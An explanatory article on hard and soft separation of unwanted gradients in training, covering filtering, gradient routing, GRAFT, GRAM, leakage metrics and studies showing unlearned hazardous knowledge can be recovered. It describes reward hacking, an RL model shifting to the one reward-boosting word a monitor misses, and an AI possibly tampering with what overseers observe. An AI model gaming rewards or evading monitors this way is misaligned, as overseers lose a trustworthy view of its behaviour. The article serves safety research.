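# Hard and Soft Separation of Unwanted Learning Signals in Neural Network Training

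## Background: how training examples change a network's parameters

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs examples through the network and slightly adjusts the parameters after each small batch. Some examples teach things that developers do not want the finished model to keep, such as how to culture a dangerous pathogen, how to infer a job applicant's race from the rest of the application, or how to get the reward for a task without doing it, which is called reward hacking. Hard separation and soft separation are two ways of handling such examples during training. Hard separation stops them from updating the parameters that will stay in the deployed model. Soft separation lets their influence through but weakens, redirects or opposes it.

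Both work by interfering with a single step of training, and that step is simple enough to follow by hand.

### One training step

A network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, sums the results, adds a further number called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) shows a toy network of thirteen neurons with 42 weights and 10 biases, whereas large language models have billions of parameters.

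For a training example with input x and correct answer y, the network produces an output ŷ. The loss is a number that measures how far ŷ is from y. The simplest choice is the squared difference, (ŷ − y)². Language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and their loss is high when they gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises and the others stay put. Taken together the entries point in the direction of steepest increase, so training moves the opposite way:

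θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes computing the gradient in two phases, a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass runs the input through the layers to produce an output, then computes the loss. The backward pass starts at the loss and works back toward the input. At each layer, it applies the chain rule, multiplying the sensitivity of the loss to the layer's output by the sensitivity of that output to the layer's inputs and parameters. This produces a gradient entry for every parameter in the network.

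A gradient over the whole training set would take far too much computation at every step. Stochastic gradient descent instead draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients, takes one step and draws the next batch. Because an average is a scaled sum, each example contributes a separate term, which a developer can alter before adding it in. An example's coefficient for a given parameter is the number that multiplies the example's gradient for that parameter. Ordinary training uses a coefficient of 1 for every example and every parameter.

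Reinforcement learning follows the same pattern, except that there is no correct answer to compare against. Instead, the model makes an attempt, a reward function scores it, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The training examples are therefore the model's own attempts, and if the reward is badly designed, some of them can teach the model behavior that nobody intended.

### Two parameters, two lessons

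Take a model with one input and two parameters, a and b, sitting side by side:

ŷ = a·x + b·x

The parameters a and b both start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.05, and the loss is (ŷ − y)². The backward pass first computes 2(ŷ − y), the rate at which the loss changes with the output. It then multiplies that value by x on each branch, so a and b have the same gradient, 2(ŷ − y)·x.

The first example is wanted, with input 1 and correct answer 3. The forward pass gives 1, which is 2 too low. The gradient is −4 for each parameter, and the step raises both from 0.5 to 0.7. The model now outputs 1.4 for this input, which is closer to 3. The second example is unwanted, with input 2 and answer 0. The model outputs 2.8, the gradient is 11.2 for each parameter, and the step lowers both from 0.7 to 0.14. The model now outputs 0.28 for the wanted input, which is further from 3 than its output of 1 before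 training.

Each parameter is now 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.56 = 0.14, and only this total is stored. A developer who later wants to remove the unwanted lesson can't tell from 0.14 how much each example contributed, and so doesn't know what to subtract. The same thing happens in full-scale training, where each example changes every parameter that helped produce the output, except those with a zero gradient, and the changes add up over millions of steps.

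One update therefore has effects well beyond the example behind it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) builds its whole analysis on this cross-effect: how a model's confidence on one example changes after it learns another. For a small step there is a handy approximation. If the model trains on example u, the loss on some other example o changes by about

−η · (∇L_o · ∇L_u)

where the dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the products. Gradients that point roughly the same way give a positive product, and learning u lowers the loss on o. Opposed gradients raise it. In the toy model, just before the second step, the wanted example's gradient is −3.2 on each parameter and the unwanted example's is 11.2, so they collide.

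Gradients that point in similar directions can cause more difficulty than gradients that conflict. For example, a single training step on a passage about how viruses enter cells may improve a model's answers both to medical students and to someone who intends harm.

### Flags and their errors

Developers can treat unwanted examples differently only if they can identify them. A flag is a label or detector output that marks an example as a source of unwanted signal, meaning gradient that should not change the kept parameters (those that stay in the deployed model).

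In large collections of text, software produces nearly all the flags. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used two stages to detect biological-weapons material. A list of key terms caught any document containing two or more of them, and a trained text classifier then reviewed those documents. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and flagged those above a threshold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) flagged individual tokens rather than whole documents. In reinforcement learning, the detector is usually a monitor that reads each attempt. The monitor may be another language model or a simple keyword check.

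A detector produces a false positive when it flags a harmless example and a false negative when it misses an unwanted one. Recall is the share of unwanted examples that the detector flags, so 95% recall means a 5% false negative rate. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 10,000 hazardous ones. A detector with 95% recall flags 9,500 of them and misses 500. If only half of its flags are correct, it also flags 9,500 harmless documents. Lowering the flagging threshold reduces the number of misses but flags more harmless documents, and raising it does the reverse. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-flag because they worried more about misses.

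The monitor's misses need not be random. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, study monitors with a blind spot, where a recognizable feature of an attempt determines whether the monitor can catch it. They don't take the lack of a flag as proof that an attempt is clean. Random misses leave a reduced sample of the unwanted behavior unflagged, while a blind spot leaves every instance of one form of it unflagged.

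### Data filtering

The simplest remedy is to drop the flagged examples and train on the rest. In the toy model, filtering out the second example leaves both parameters at 0.7. A filtered example contributes no gradient to any parameter, so the separation is about as clean as possible, and filtering requires no change to the training procedure.

Filtering single tokens takes a little more care, because the surrounding text still has to make sense. Rathi and Radford describe two versions. Loss masking keeps the flagged token in the text as context for later tokens, but leaves the gradient from predicting it out of the parameter update. Removal also leaves out that gradient, but replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the token and the text has gaps.

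All of this depends on accurate flags. An unflagged hazardous document trains every parameter at full strength, just as a recipe or a news story would. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Data Filtering* that missed documents may matter more as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example and a few missed documents could be enough to teach a dangerous skill.

Flagging more aggressively leads to the other problem, which is that flagged data are often useful. Rathi and Radford discuss English documents that contain a short run of French. A developer who wants a model with no French, and who can flag only whole documents, must either discard good English or train on the French. Flagging individual tokens reduces this problem, but it cannot help when a model would learn both wanted and unwanted things from the same sentence.

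*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is simply biological knowledge. A narrow data filter might leave enough general biology for a model to work out the rest, while a filter broad enough to prevent that could leave the model useless at biology. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) raises the same problem about the data left after filtering, which still teach some of the target subject along with useful skills. Stricter filtering removes more of both.

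Even a perfect detector of harmful samples would not guarantee that the trained model is unable to do the harmful task. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a short formal argument for this. If a filter removes every harmful sample, and the safe samples were drawn independently of the harmful ones, then the trained parameters have zero mutual information with the removed data. This means that inspecting the parameters gives no clue about which harmful samples the filter removed. But the result concerns only those particular samples, and does not limit how well the model can do the harmful task using what it learned from safe ones.

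That last difficulty comes partly from the nature of knowledge, and no training method is likely to remove it. The problem with flags looks easier to solve.

### Blocking a gradient and deleting parameters

A developer can run a flagged example through the network and control where its gradient goes, instead of dropping the example. The basic tool is the stop-gradient, which leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass and blocks its gradient in the backward pass. The documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, illustrates it with the function x² at x = 3. Normally, the value is 9 and the gradient is 6. With a stop-gradient around x, the value is still 9 but the gradient is 0, because the backward pass treats x as a constant.

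In the toy model, let a be the kept parameter and b a removable one, set aside to take up unwanted learning. On the flagged example, put a stop-gradient (written sg) around a's branch:

ŷ = sg(a·x) + b·x

The output and the error are both still 2.8, but the update now changes only b, which drops from 0.7 to 0.14 while a stays at 0.7. After training, ablation deletes the removable parameters or sets them to zero, leaving ŷ = 0.7·x. The unwanted update has not affected a, which would have ended at 0.14 under ordinary training.

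Cloud and colleagues use a slightly more general form. If h is the output of some layer and m is a mask value chosen for the example at hand, they replace h with

m·h + (1 − m)·sg(h)

The two terms always add up to h, so the forward pass does not change. In the backward pass, only the first term carries a gradient, which is multiplied by m. Setting m to 1 gives ordinary training, setting it to 0 blocks the gradient at that point, and a value in between weakens the gradient.

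In the toy model, ablating b also removes half of what the wanted example taught, because b had taken up that half. Cloud and colleagues repair this kind of damage with a very short round of further training on wanted data after the ablation. Shilov and colleagues prepare for it by switching off the removable parameters for some wanted examples during training, so that the kept parameters learn to work without them.

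A second problem is that the unwanted example can affect a through b's contribution to the forward pass, even though none of its gradient reaches a. Suppose the model trains on the wanted example again before the ablation. With b at 0.14, the model outputs 0.84, and the step moves a from 0.7 to 0.916. If the developer had filtered out the unwanted example, b would still be 0.7, the output would be 1.4, and the step would move a only to 0.86.

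The best reason to train on flagged examples, even though ablation will discard what the network learns from them, is that doing so may also help with examples the flags miss. Once the removable parameters can produce the unwanted behavior, what the network learns about it from unflagged examples may also go into those parameters instead of the kept ones. Cloud and colleagues call this hypothesis absorption. If it holds, and the flags are incomplete, blocking the flagged examples' gradients from the kept parameters could keep more of the unwanted behavior out of the final network than filtering out those examples would.

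### Four families of method

Gradient routing, the approach just described, masks the gradients of flagged examples so that they update only a chosen part of the network. Conditional computation uses gates to set how much each module contributes to the output for a given input. Each gate is a number, often computed by the network itself, and a module whose gate is zero learns nothing from that input. Multitask gradient surgery, described in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), compares the gradients of different tasks and, where two conflict, removes from each the component that opposes the other. Adversarial feature removal trains a second network to predict an unwanted attribute from the first network's internal values, and trains the first to make that prediction fail.

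These methods were developed for different problems. Yu and colleagues want the network to succeed at every task and don't plan to delete any, so their results are little evidence of how well their method would contain a hazardous lesson. All four families can be compared by how much unwanted signal reaches the kept parameters and by whether the separation holds up under optimization. Theoptimization matters because each further training step lowers the loss by whatever route remains open, including routes around the barrier.

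## What makes a separation hard or soft

Take one training step and look only at the kept parameters. Number the examples in the batch from 1 to B, let g_i be the gradient of example i's loss with respect to the kept parameters, and let c_i be its coefficient. The step is

θ_kept ← θ_kept − (η / B) · (c_1·g_1 + c_2·g_2 + … + c_B·g_B)

A separation is hard if the coefficient on each flagged example's gradient is exactly 0 for every kept parameter at every step. It is soft if unwanted examples still change the kept parameters, but their gradients are scaled down, reversed or partly removed, or a penalty opposes the change. A hard separation can still leak, because an unwanted example that the detector misses has a coefficient of 1 and changes the kept parameters at full strength.

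Ward and colleagues write their update in nearly this form. Their method, GRAFT, adds two equal sets of neurons to a frozen language model, one to keep and one to delete, and trains both with reinforcement learning. An unflagged attempt has a coefficient of 1 on both sets, while a flagged attempt has 0 on the kept set and 2 on the removable set. The 2 compensates for blocking one of the two equal sets, which on average halves the push toward the flagged behavior. Without this correction, the model would learn flagged behavior more slowly than unflagged behavior, so the monitor would indirectly act as a reward signal.

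The formula assumes that the loss splits into one term per example, which is not quite true in reinforcement learning. GRAFT scores each attempt against other attempts at the same prompt, subtracting their average reward and dividing by the spread. Ward and colleagues leave flagged attempts out of the average but not out of the spread, so a flagged attempt still slightly rescales the updates from the other attempts. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient size, which would cancel much of the coefficients' rescaling. Ward and colleagues therefore estimate that size as if every coefficient were 1.

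### One formula for every mask weight

Cloud and colleagues define gradient routing at a finer grain. They treat the network as a graph in which each node is a computed value and each edge runs from a value to a later one that depends on it. For a training example z_i and a node v, the routed derivative of the loss is

∂̃L(z_i)/∂̃v = Σ_u α^i_(v,u) · ∂̃L(z_i)/∂̃u · ∂u(z_i)/∂v

The sum is over the nodes u that use v directly, and the calculation starts from 1 at the loss and works backward. Without the α, this is the chain rule. The developer chooses an α for each edge and each example. The tildes indicate that the result is no longer a true derivative once some α differs from 1.

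The code is short. In PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, it comes down to this:

```python
def forward(x, masks):
    for layer, m in zip(layers, masks):
        h = layer(x)
        x = m * h + (1 - m) * h.detach()
    return x
```

The `detach` call is PyTorch's stop-gradient, and the fourth line is the masking expression from the toy model, applied to each layer. The weight m can also be negative.

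Just before the unwanted example, a and b in the toy model are both 0.7, and each has a gradient of 11.2. The effect on a depends on the weight α on its branch. With α = 1, a falls to 0.14. With α = 0.2 it falls to 0.588, and with α = 0 it stays at 0.7. With α = −0.75 it rises to 1.12, because the step moves a away from the unwanted answer. The removable b falls to 0.14 in all four cases.

Most, but not all, of Cloud and colleagues' masks are binary. In an experiment on removing what a small model knew about trees and forests, they gave each word a weight based on how much more often it appeared in forest stories than in others. On the kept neurons of the masked layers, "tree" had a weight of −0.75, "bird" about 0.27 and "room" 1. When they removed virology from a larger model, they gave 20 chosen words a weight of −0.00000005, which is effectively zero. The story experiment is soft by the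 definition above, even though it belongs to the gradient routing family.

If the weights are on the edges that leave parameters, the routed derivative reduces to the coefficient formula. Cloud and colleagues describe this as choosing a learning rate for every parameter and every example. They apply their own masks to activations, the values passed between layers, where a weight of 0 doesn't guarantee a coefficient of 0.

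In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, masking hidden values doesn't stop a flagged example from updating all the kept parameters. Each transformer block contains a weight matrix that computes hidden values and a second matrix, the down-projection, that maps them back to the block's output. The backward pass reaches the down-projection before the mask, so a zero mask on the hidden values blocks the gradient to the first matrix, but the flagged example still updates the down-projection at full strength. Shilov and colleagues point out this problem. Their method, selective gradient masking, computes a flagged example's gradients as usual and then sets the entries for kept parameters to zero. They make an exception in one experiment, on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, where they let Spanish text update the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), which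 stay in the model.

Masks on activations can also distort the gradients that remain. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda for gradient routing, explains how this happens in networks where a copy of each block's input skips the block and joins its output. If a mask blocks the gradient at the block's output, earlier layers still learn through the skip path, but their updates leave out those layers' effect through the block. The gradient then points in a different direction, so multiplying g_i by a single coefficient cannot reproduce it.

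### Fixed or learned, forward or backward

Whether a separation is hard depends on whether the coefficient is zero. It does not depend on whether the choice is discrete, who sets the coefficient, whether the developer fixed the rule in advance, or where the coefficient acts.

A coefficient that the developer fixes at 0 stays at 0 regardless of the loss. A gate that the network computes depends on trained parameters, so a gate near 0 now may open later if opening it lowers the loss. *Selective modularity* suggests using a classifier's estimated probability that a token involves some concept to decide how strongly to route it. The classifier is trained separately, and training the main network doesn't change it, so it counts as fixed for this purpose. Gradient surgery is in between, since its rule is fixed but its effect depends on the gradients in each batch.

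A single layer can contain both learned numbers and numbers fixed by developers. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to either of two targets in a small grid. A learned gate mixed the outputs of two subnetworks, one for each target. The developers fixed the stop-gradients, which sent each labeled episode's update to the matching subnetwork.

*Model Parallelism With Subnetwork Data Parallelism* (2025), which is about saving memory when many machines train one model, offers useful terms for where the coefficient acts. Backward masking runs the whole network and masks only the gradients, while forward masking also leaves the masked parameters out of the computation. In the toy model, both leave a at 0.7 but change b by different amounts. Under backward masking, the output is 2.8 and b falls to 0.14. Under forward masking, the output is only 1.4 because a's branch is missing, and b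 falls to 0.42.

DEMix, an earlier design for language models, gives each subject its own subnetwork and runs only that subnetwork on text about the subject. Cloud and colleagues argue that absorption can't happen in DEMix, because the removable parameters take no part in the forward pass on examples that the flags miss.

A reward penalty acts on the loss instead. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an attempt's gradient is proportional to its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. A penalty that turns an advantage of 1 into −1 has the same effect on that attempt's update as a coefficient of −1. But the penalty applies equally to every parameter, so it creates no removable part. Some training runs combine the approaches. In their smallest environments, Ward and colleagues prevent flagged attempts from changing the kept neurons in most updates, but they also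 train the kept neurons alone with a reward penalty, which lets some of the monitor's signal reach them.

### Borderline cases

Top-k routing in a mixture-of-experts model is a soft separation on its own. For each token, a router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, and runs only the k with the highest scores, so the weights of the other experts get exactly zero gradient from that token. But the attention layers and embeddings process every token and stay in the deployed model, so hazardous text updates them as usual. The router may also send the next hazardous token to an expert that stays in the deployed model.

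*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) closes most of these gaps, making the separation hard for the experts but soft for the router. The method freezes the shared layers while it moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts, and hazardous tokens update no other experts. On general text, it sets the removable experts' scores to minus infinity before the top-k choice, so the router cannot pick them. However, hazardous and general text both still update the router, including the part that scores the kept experts.

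A coefficient can also be random. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that gives each restricted subject its own small module. GRAM always updates that module on the subject's text, and updates the rest of the network with a set probability, which was 0.3 in an experiment on children's stories and 0.5 in one on virology and other technical subjects. The coefficient is 0 or 1 at any one step, but the separation is soft because the kept parameters learn from a large share of the restricted text over a whole run. Roland and colleagues accept this because a higher probability makes the model more competent at the subject while the module is attached, although it also makes the removal less clean.

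Using a negative coefficient instead of zero is soft separation, because the unwanted example still changes the kept parameters, pushing them away from the unwanted lesson. If the wanted and unwanted gradients point in similar directions, reversing the unwanted one also raises the loss on wanted examples, so a model pushed to be worse at weapons biology may also get worse at medicine. Cloud and colleagues speculate that routing particular words can make the two sets of parameters work against each other, with the kept parameters making those words less likely and the removable ones making them more likely. The model would then probably work poorly after ablation.

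Gradient reversal, a form of adversarial feature removal, multiplies the attribute predictor's gradient by −λ where it enters the main network. In the routed derivative, this is one edge with α = −λ for every example. This separation is also soft, because the main task's gradient still has a coefficient of 1 and may train the network to encode the attribute.

A single coefficient can't describe how a projection changes a gradient. Suppose an unwanted example has the gradient (3, 4) on two kept parameters, and a projection removes the first component. The remaining gradient is (0, 4), which has four-fifths of the original length. The coefficient is 0 for the first component and 1 for the second. A projection would be hard only if it removed the whole unwanted gradient every time.

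### Imperfect recall as a coefficient

Suppose a hard mask relies on a detector with 80% recall. Of every 100 unwanted examples, 80 get a coefficient of 0 and 20 get a coefficient of 1, for an average of 0.2. A soft method that multiplied all 100 gradients by 0.2 would let through the same amount of unwanted gradient on average.

That comparison is generous to the soft method, which would need perfect recall to put 0.2 on every unwanted example. For a detector with recall r and a coefficient c on flagged examples, the average is

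r·c + (1 − r)

With the same 80% detector and c = 0.2, the average is 0.36. For a given detector, a hard mask therefore lets through less on average than any coefficient between 0 and 1, but its average can't fall below 1 − r. Shilov and colleagues cite a hazardous-biology classifier from O'Brien and colleagues that has 98% recall, which gives an average of 0.02, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

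The 80% mask matches a coefficient of 0.2 only to first order, meaning in the expected change from one small step at the same starting point, and only if the misses are random. Random misses are a fair sample of the unwanted examples, so on average their gradients add up to a fifth of the total and point the same way. Even with random misses, the two methods diverge over several steps. In the toy model with b removed and a at 0.7, one full-strength step on the unwanted example takes a to 0.42, while five steps at a coefficient of 0.2 take it only to about 0.46, because each step shrinks the error that drives the next.

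The gradient noise also differs. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares multiplying an underrepresented group's gradients by a larger number with drawing its examples more often. Both methods give the same expected gradient but different variance. In one simulation, multiplying the group's gradients by 6 made training jump from near the best solution to a worse one within a few steps, while drawing the group more often kept it near the best one. Methods with the same expected gradient can therefore produce different outcomes, although this particular failure doesn't carry over to a coefficient of 0.2, which reduces the noise from unwanted examples.

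If the detector's misses are systematic, the mask and the coefficient no longer match, even for a single step. Suppose 80 of the 100 unwanted examples are of a kind the detector always catches, each with the gradient (1, 0) on two kept parameters. The other 20 are of a kind it never catches, each with the gradient (0, 1). The gradients sum to (80, 20). A coefficient of 0.2 lets through (16, 4), and so does a mask with random misses, on average. A mask based on this detector lets through (0, 20). Its recall is still 80%, but the kept parameters learn the undetected behavior at five times the strength they would with the coefficient.

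Recall can also change during reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own examples. One of Ward and colleagues' environments gives extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" to an answer, and the monitor flags all of them except "indeed". If each answer contained one of the four words and the model used them equally often, recall would be 75%. If the model used only "indeed", recall would be zero and the average coefficient would be 1. *Selective modularity* expects labels to be missing in practice for similar reasons, since some behavior is harder to judge and an AI system might tamper with what its overseers observe.

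### The methods compared

Sorted by the same three questions, the main methods come out as follows.

| Method | Coefficient of unwanted examples on kept parameters | What sets it | Where it acts | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0 if flagged | Developer, using flags | Training data | Hard |
| Gradient routing with zero masks on activations (Cloud and colleagues) | 0 where every path crosses a mask; nonzero in the down-projection and unmasked layers | Developer, using flags | Backward pass | Hard for part of the network |
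| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | 0 if flagged | Developer, using flags | Backward pass | Hard, unless embeddings are left unmasked |
| GRAFT (Ward and colleagues) | 0 if flagged | Developer, using a monitor | Backward pass | Hard, unless combined with a penalty |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 0 or 1 at random | Developer, using subject labels | Backward pass | Soft |
| Top-k expert routing | 0 on unselected experts; nonzero on selected experts and shared layers | Learned router | Forward pass, and so the backward pass | Soft |
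| Continuous gates | Varies with the gate | Learned gate | Forward pass, and so the backward pass | Soft |
| Gradient surgery | 0 along a conflicting direction, 1 along the others | Fixed rule applied to each batch's gradients | Backward pass | Soft |
| Gradient reversal | 1 for the main task, −λ for the predictor's loss | Developer sets λ; the predictor is learned | Backward pass | Soft |
| Negative multiplier | Below 0 if flagged | Developer, using flags | Backward pass | Soft |
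| Reward penalty | Lowered, often below 0, if flagged | Developer, using a monitor | Loss | Soft |

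## What leakage and stability mean, and how each is measured

A coefficient describes one update, but leakage builds up over a whole training run, and the finished network contains no record of it. Researchers estimate it in four main ways: how far unwanted examples moved the kept parameters, how well the model does on the unwanted subject after ablation, how fast further training brings the ability back, and whether a new classifier can find the information in the model's internal values. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model.

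### Movement of the kept parameters

The most direct approach is to add up the changes that unwanted examples make to the kept parameters. In the toy model, ordinary training on the unwanted example moves a by −0.56, and a stop-gradient reduces this change to 0. For a real network, researchers usually report the length of the gradient. Shilov and colleagues divide it by the length of the parameter vector, giving |∇θ|/|θ|, to compare a large kept part with a small removable one.

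The size of an update is a poor guide to what the parameters learned. In a bilingual model with a removable part for Spanish, Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish and English text produced updates of similar size in the kept parameters. Yet in other runs of the same setup, leaving up to a fifth of the Spanish unflagged did little to improve the ablated model's Spanish. They suspect that the direction of the updates matters as much as their size, which fits the dot-product approximation given earlier. Size does carry some information. *WARP* (2025), a paper on protecting unlearned models from privacy attacks, cites evidence that attackers can more easily tell that an example was in the training set if it produced large gradients during training.

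Distance is also a poor guide because different parameters can compute the same function. In many networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. *WARP* uses such symmetries to move a model's parameters away from their original values while preserving its performance on the data it should keep.

Unwanted examples can also move the kept parameters indirectly. In the toy model, the next wanted step took a to 0.916, instead of the 0.86 it would have reached after filtering. Summing the unwanted example's gradients on a would not reveal this difference of 0.056, because those gradients were all 0. Comparing two complete runs would reveal it, but it would be wrong to count the difference as unwanted learning, because the unwanted answer was 0 and increasing a moves the output further from 0.

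### Loss after ablation, counted in tokens

The second measure is the ablated model's loss or accuracy on the unwanted domain. Small models can't answer exam questions, so researchers use loss for them, but raw losses are hard to interpret. As Shilov and colleagues point out, bringing a loss down from 10 to 9 takes far less data and computing than bringing it from 3 to 2. They therefore convert the loss into an amount of text:

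leakage = N_equivalent / N_unflagged

N_unflagged is the number of unwanted tokens that the flags missed. N_equivalent is the number of unwanted tokens that an ordinary model, also trained on the same wanted text, needs to reach the same loss on the unwanted domain.

To find N_equivalent, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories in their dataset plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve of Spanish loss against Spanish tokens seen. They then located the ablated model's loss on the curve, drawing a straight line between the two nearest ordinary models. (Their formal definition lists the flagged Spanish among the ordinary model's wanted data, which appears to be a slip.)

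The full Spanish dataset had 718 million tokens. In one run the flags missed 20% of them, or about 144 million. After ablation, the model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7%

Data filtering scores 1 by definition. Filtering with the same flags means training an ordinary model on the English text plus the 144 million Spanish tokens that the flags missed. That model is a point on the curve, so N_equivalent equals N_unflagged. A score below 1 therefore means that a method kept out more than filtering would have with the same flags. In these experiments, larger models scored lower.

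The ratio's numerator includes everything the kept parameters learned about Spanish, from flagged and unflagged text alike, while its denominator counts only unflagged text. Flagged text contributes to the numerator because it also updated the embeddings, which stay in the model. If the flags were perfect, the denominator would be 0 and the ratio would be undefined, however much leaked through the embeddings. The first million tokens of a language also usually lower the loss far more than the hundredth million, so 0.7% of the tokens does not mean 0.7% of the ability, and a small ratio can reflect a fair amount of learning.

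### Logit calibration

Ablation can also raise the loss without removing much knowledge. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln(50,257), about 10.8. An ablated model can have a higher loss than that if it gives every Spanish word a probability close to zero, even if it still ranks the Spanish words correctly.

Shilov and colleagues correct for this with logit calibration. A logit is the score that a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. After training, they add one adjustable constant to each token's logit and train only these 50,257 constants, to minimize

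loss on unwanted text + 100 × loss on wanted text

The factor of 100 stops the constants from improving the Spanish by making the English worse. Each constant is the same in every context, so calibration can make the Spanish word "perro" more likely overall but can't teach the model where it belongs in a sentence. A Spanish loss that stays high after calibration is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues calibrate the filtered models the same way, which keeps the comparison fair.

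However, they left calibration out of the leakage figures to simplify the comparison between model sizes. If ablation lowered the logits of Spanish words in general, the uncalibrated loss was too high and the 0.7% is an underestimate.

Even after calibration, a few terrible predictions can make the average loss high when the model still knows most of the subject. Shilov and colleagues checked for this in a model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, and found that the increase in loss was spread over many biology tokens. Loss also measures how well a model predicts text, which is only a stand-in for how well it can use the knowledge. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, names this as a limitation of the tests of GRAM, the method with a small module for each restricted subject.

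### Low scores with the knowledge intact

Researchers can test larger models with exams, but a low score does not prove that the knowledge is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

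凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, reports how unlearned models scored on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. In the usual version, the model picks a letter from A to D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give. Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

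They also looked inside the models, which had about 460,000 neurons each. In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Some unlearning methods had in effect installed a trigger, so that cybersecurity text disrupted the model's internal computation. These included the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam. Other methods seemed to let the answer form partway through the network and then suppress it near the output. One of these was gradient ascent, which raises the loss on hazardous text and so amounts to a negative coefficient.

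In models unlearned with two methods called K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the internal values in one common direction. Removing just that direction raised the share of questions on which the models ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%, so the knowledge was probably still in the models.

Hiding and removal can also occur together. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* attributes part of the effect of RMU, a well-known unlearning method, to large amounts of junk in the values passed between layers. Some of the knowledge was still inaccessible after the junk was cleared away.

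A Microsoft study found a similar gap by changing only the questions. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) report that standard tests suggested successful forgetting, but changed questions and strategic prompts gave different results. *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. The typical rate was presumably lower.

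All these results come from models that had learned the material before anyone tried to remove it. Gradient routing may do better, since it is designed to keep the material out of the retained parameters from the start, but a low exam score alone couldn't show that it does.

### Relearning tests

The third measure is a relearning test. After the removal, the model is fine-tuned, which means it is trained further on a small, chosen dataset, and the test tracks how quickly the unwanted ability returns. If the model still has the underlying knowledge, small changes to its parameters may be enough to restore the ability, whereas a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from scratch.

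If researchers fine-tune a model on the same facts they later test, even a model that was never trained on them before will improve. According to 凤凰网, Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in 2024 by fine-tuning on some of the removed facts and testing on others that a model couldn't infer from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) splits the data similarly. It retrains the model on 10% or 30% of the unwanted examples at several learning rates, then reports the highest score on the rest. It also retrains the model on 1,000 harmless instruction-following examples to test whether ordinary use could undo the removal by accident.

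*BLUR* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on harmless text can restore unlearned knowledge even when the text doesn't contain the answers, and that text closer to the unlearned material restores more. This is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, because the fine-tuning data could not have taught the model those answers.

Shilov and colleagues instead measure how long full recovery takes. They fine-tune the ablated model on equal parts unwanted and wanted text, and count the steps until its loss on the unwanted domain matches that of a model trained with no removal. Each step uses 260,000 unwanted tokens. This training itself teaches the subject, so the count is only meaningful when compared with a filtered model's. A model that is worse at everything might also relearn slowly, so they repeat the test on filtered models stopped early in training, when those models' general knowledge is no better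 than the ablated model's.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains that unequal starting points can also spoil a comparison. If fine-tuning takes one model from 30% to 50% accuracy and another from 45% to 55%, the second gains less but ends up more accurate. The paper's remedy is to save a copy of the model after every pass of unlearning, attack all the copies, and compare those that started from nearly the same accuracy.

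A failed relearning attack is weak evidence of removal. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that existing fine-tuning attacks did little to restore an unlearned category in image classifiers. Yet images from that category still formed clusters in the networks' internal values, and the paper presents an attack based on them.

### Reading the internal values with a fresh classifier

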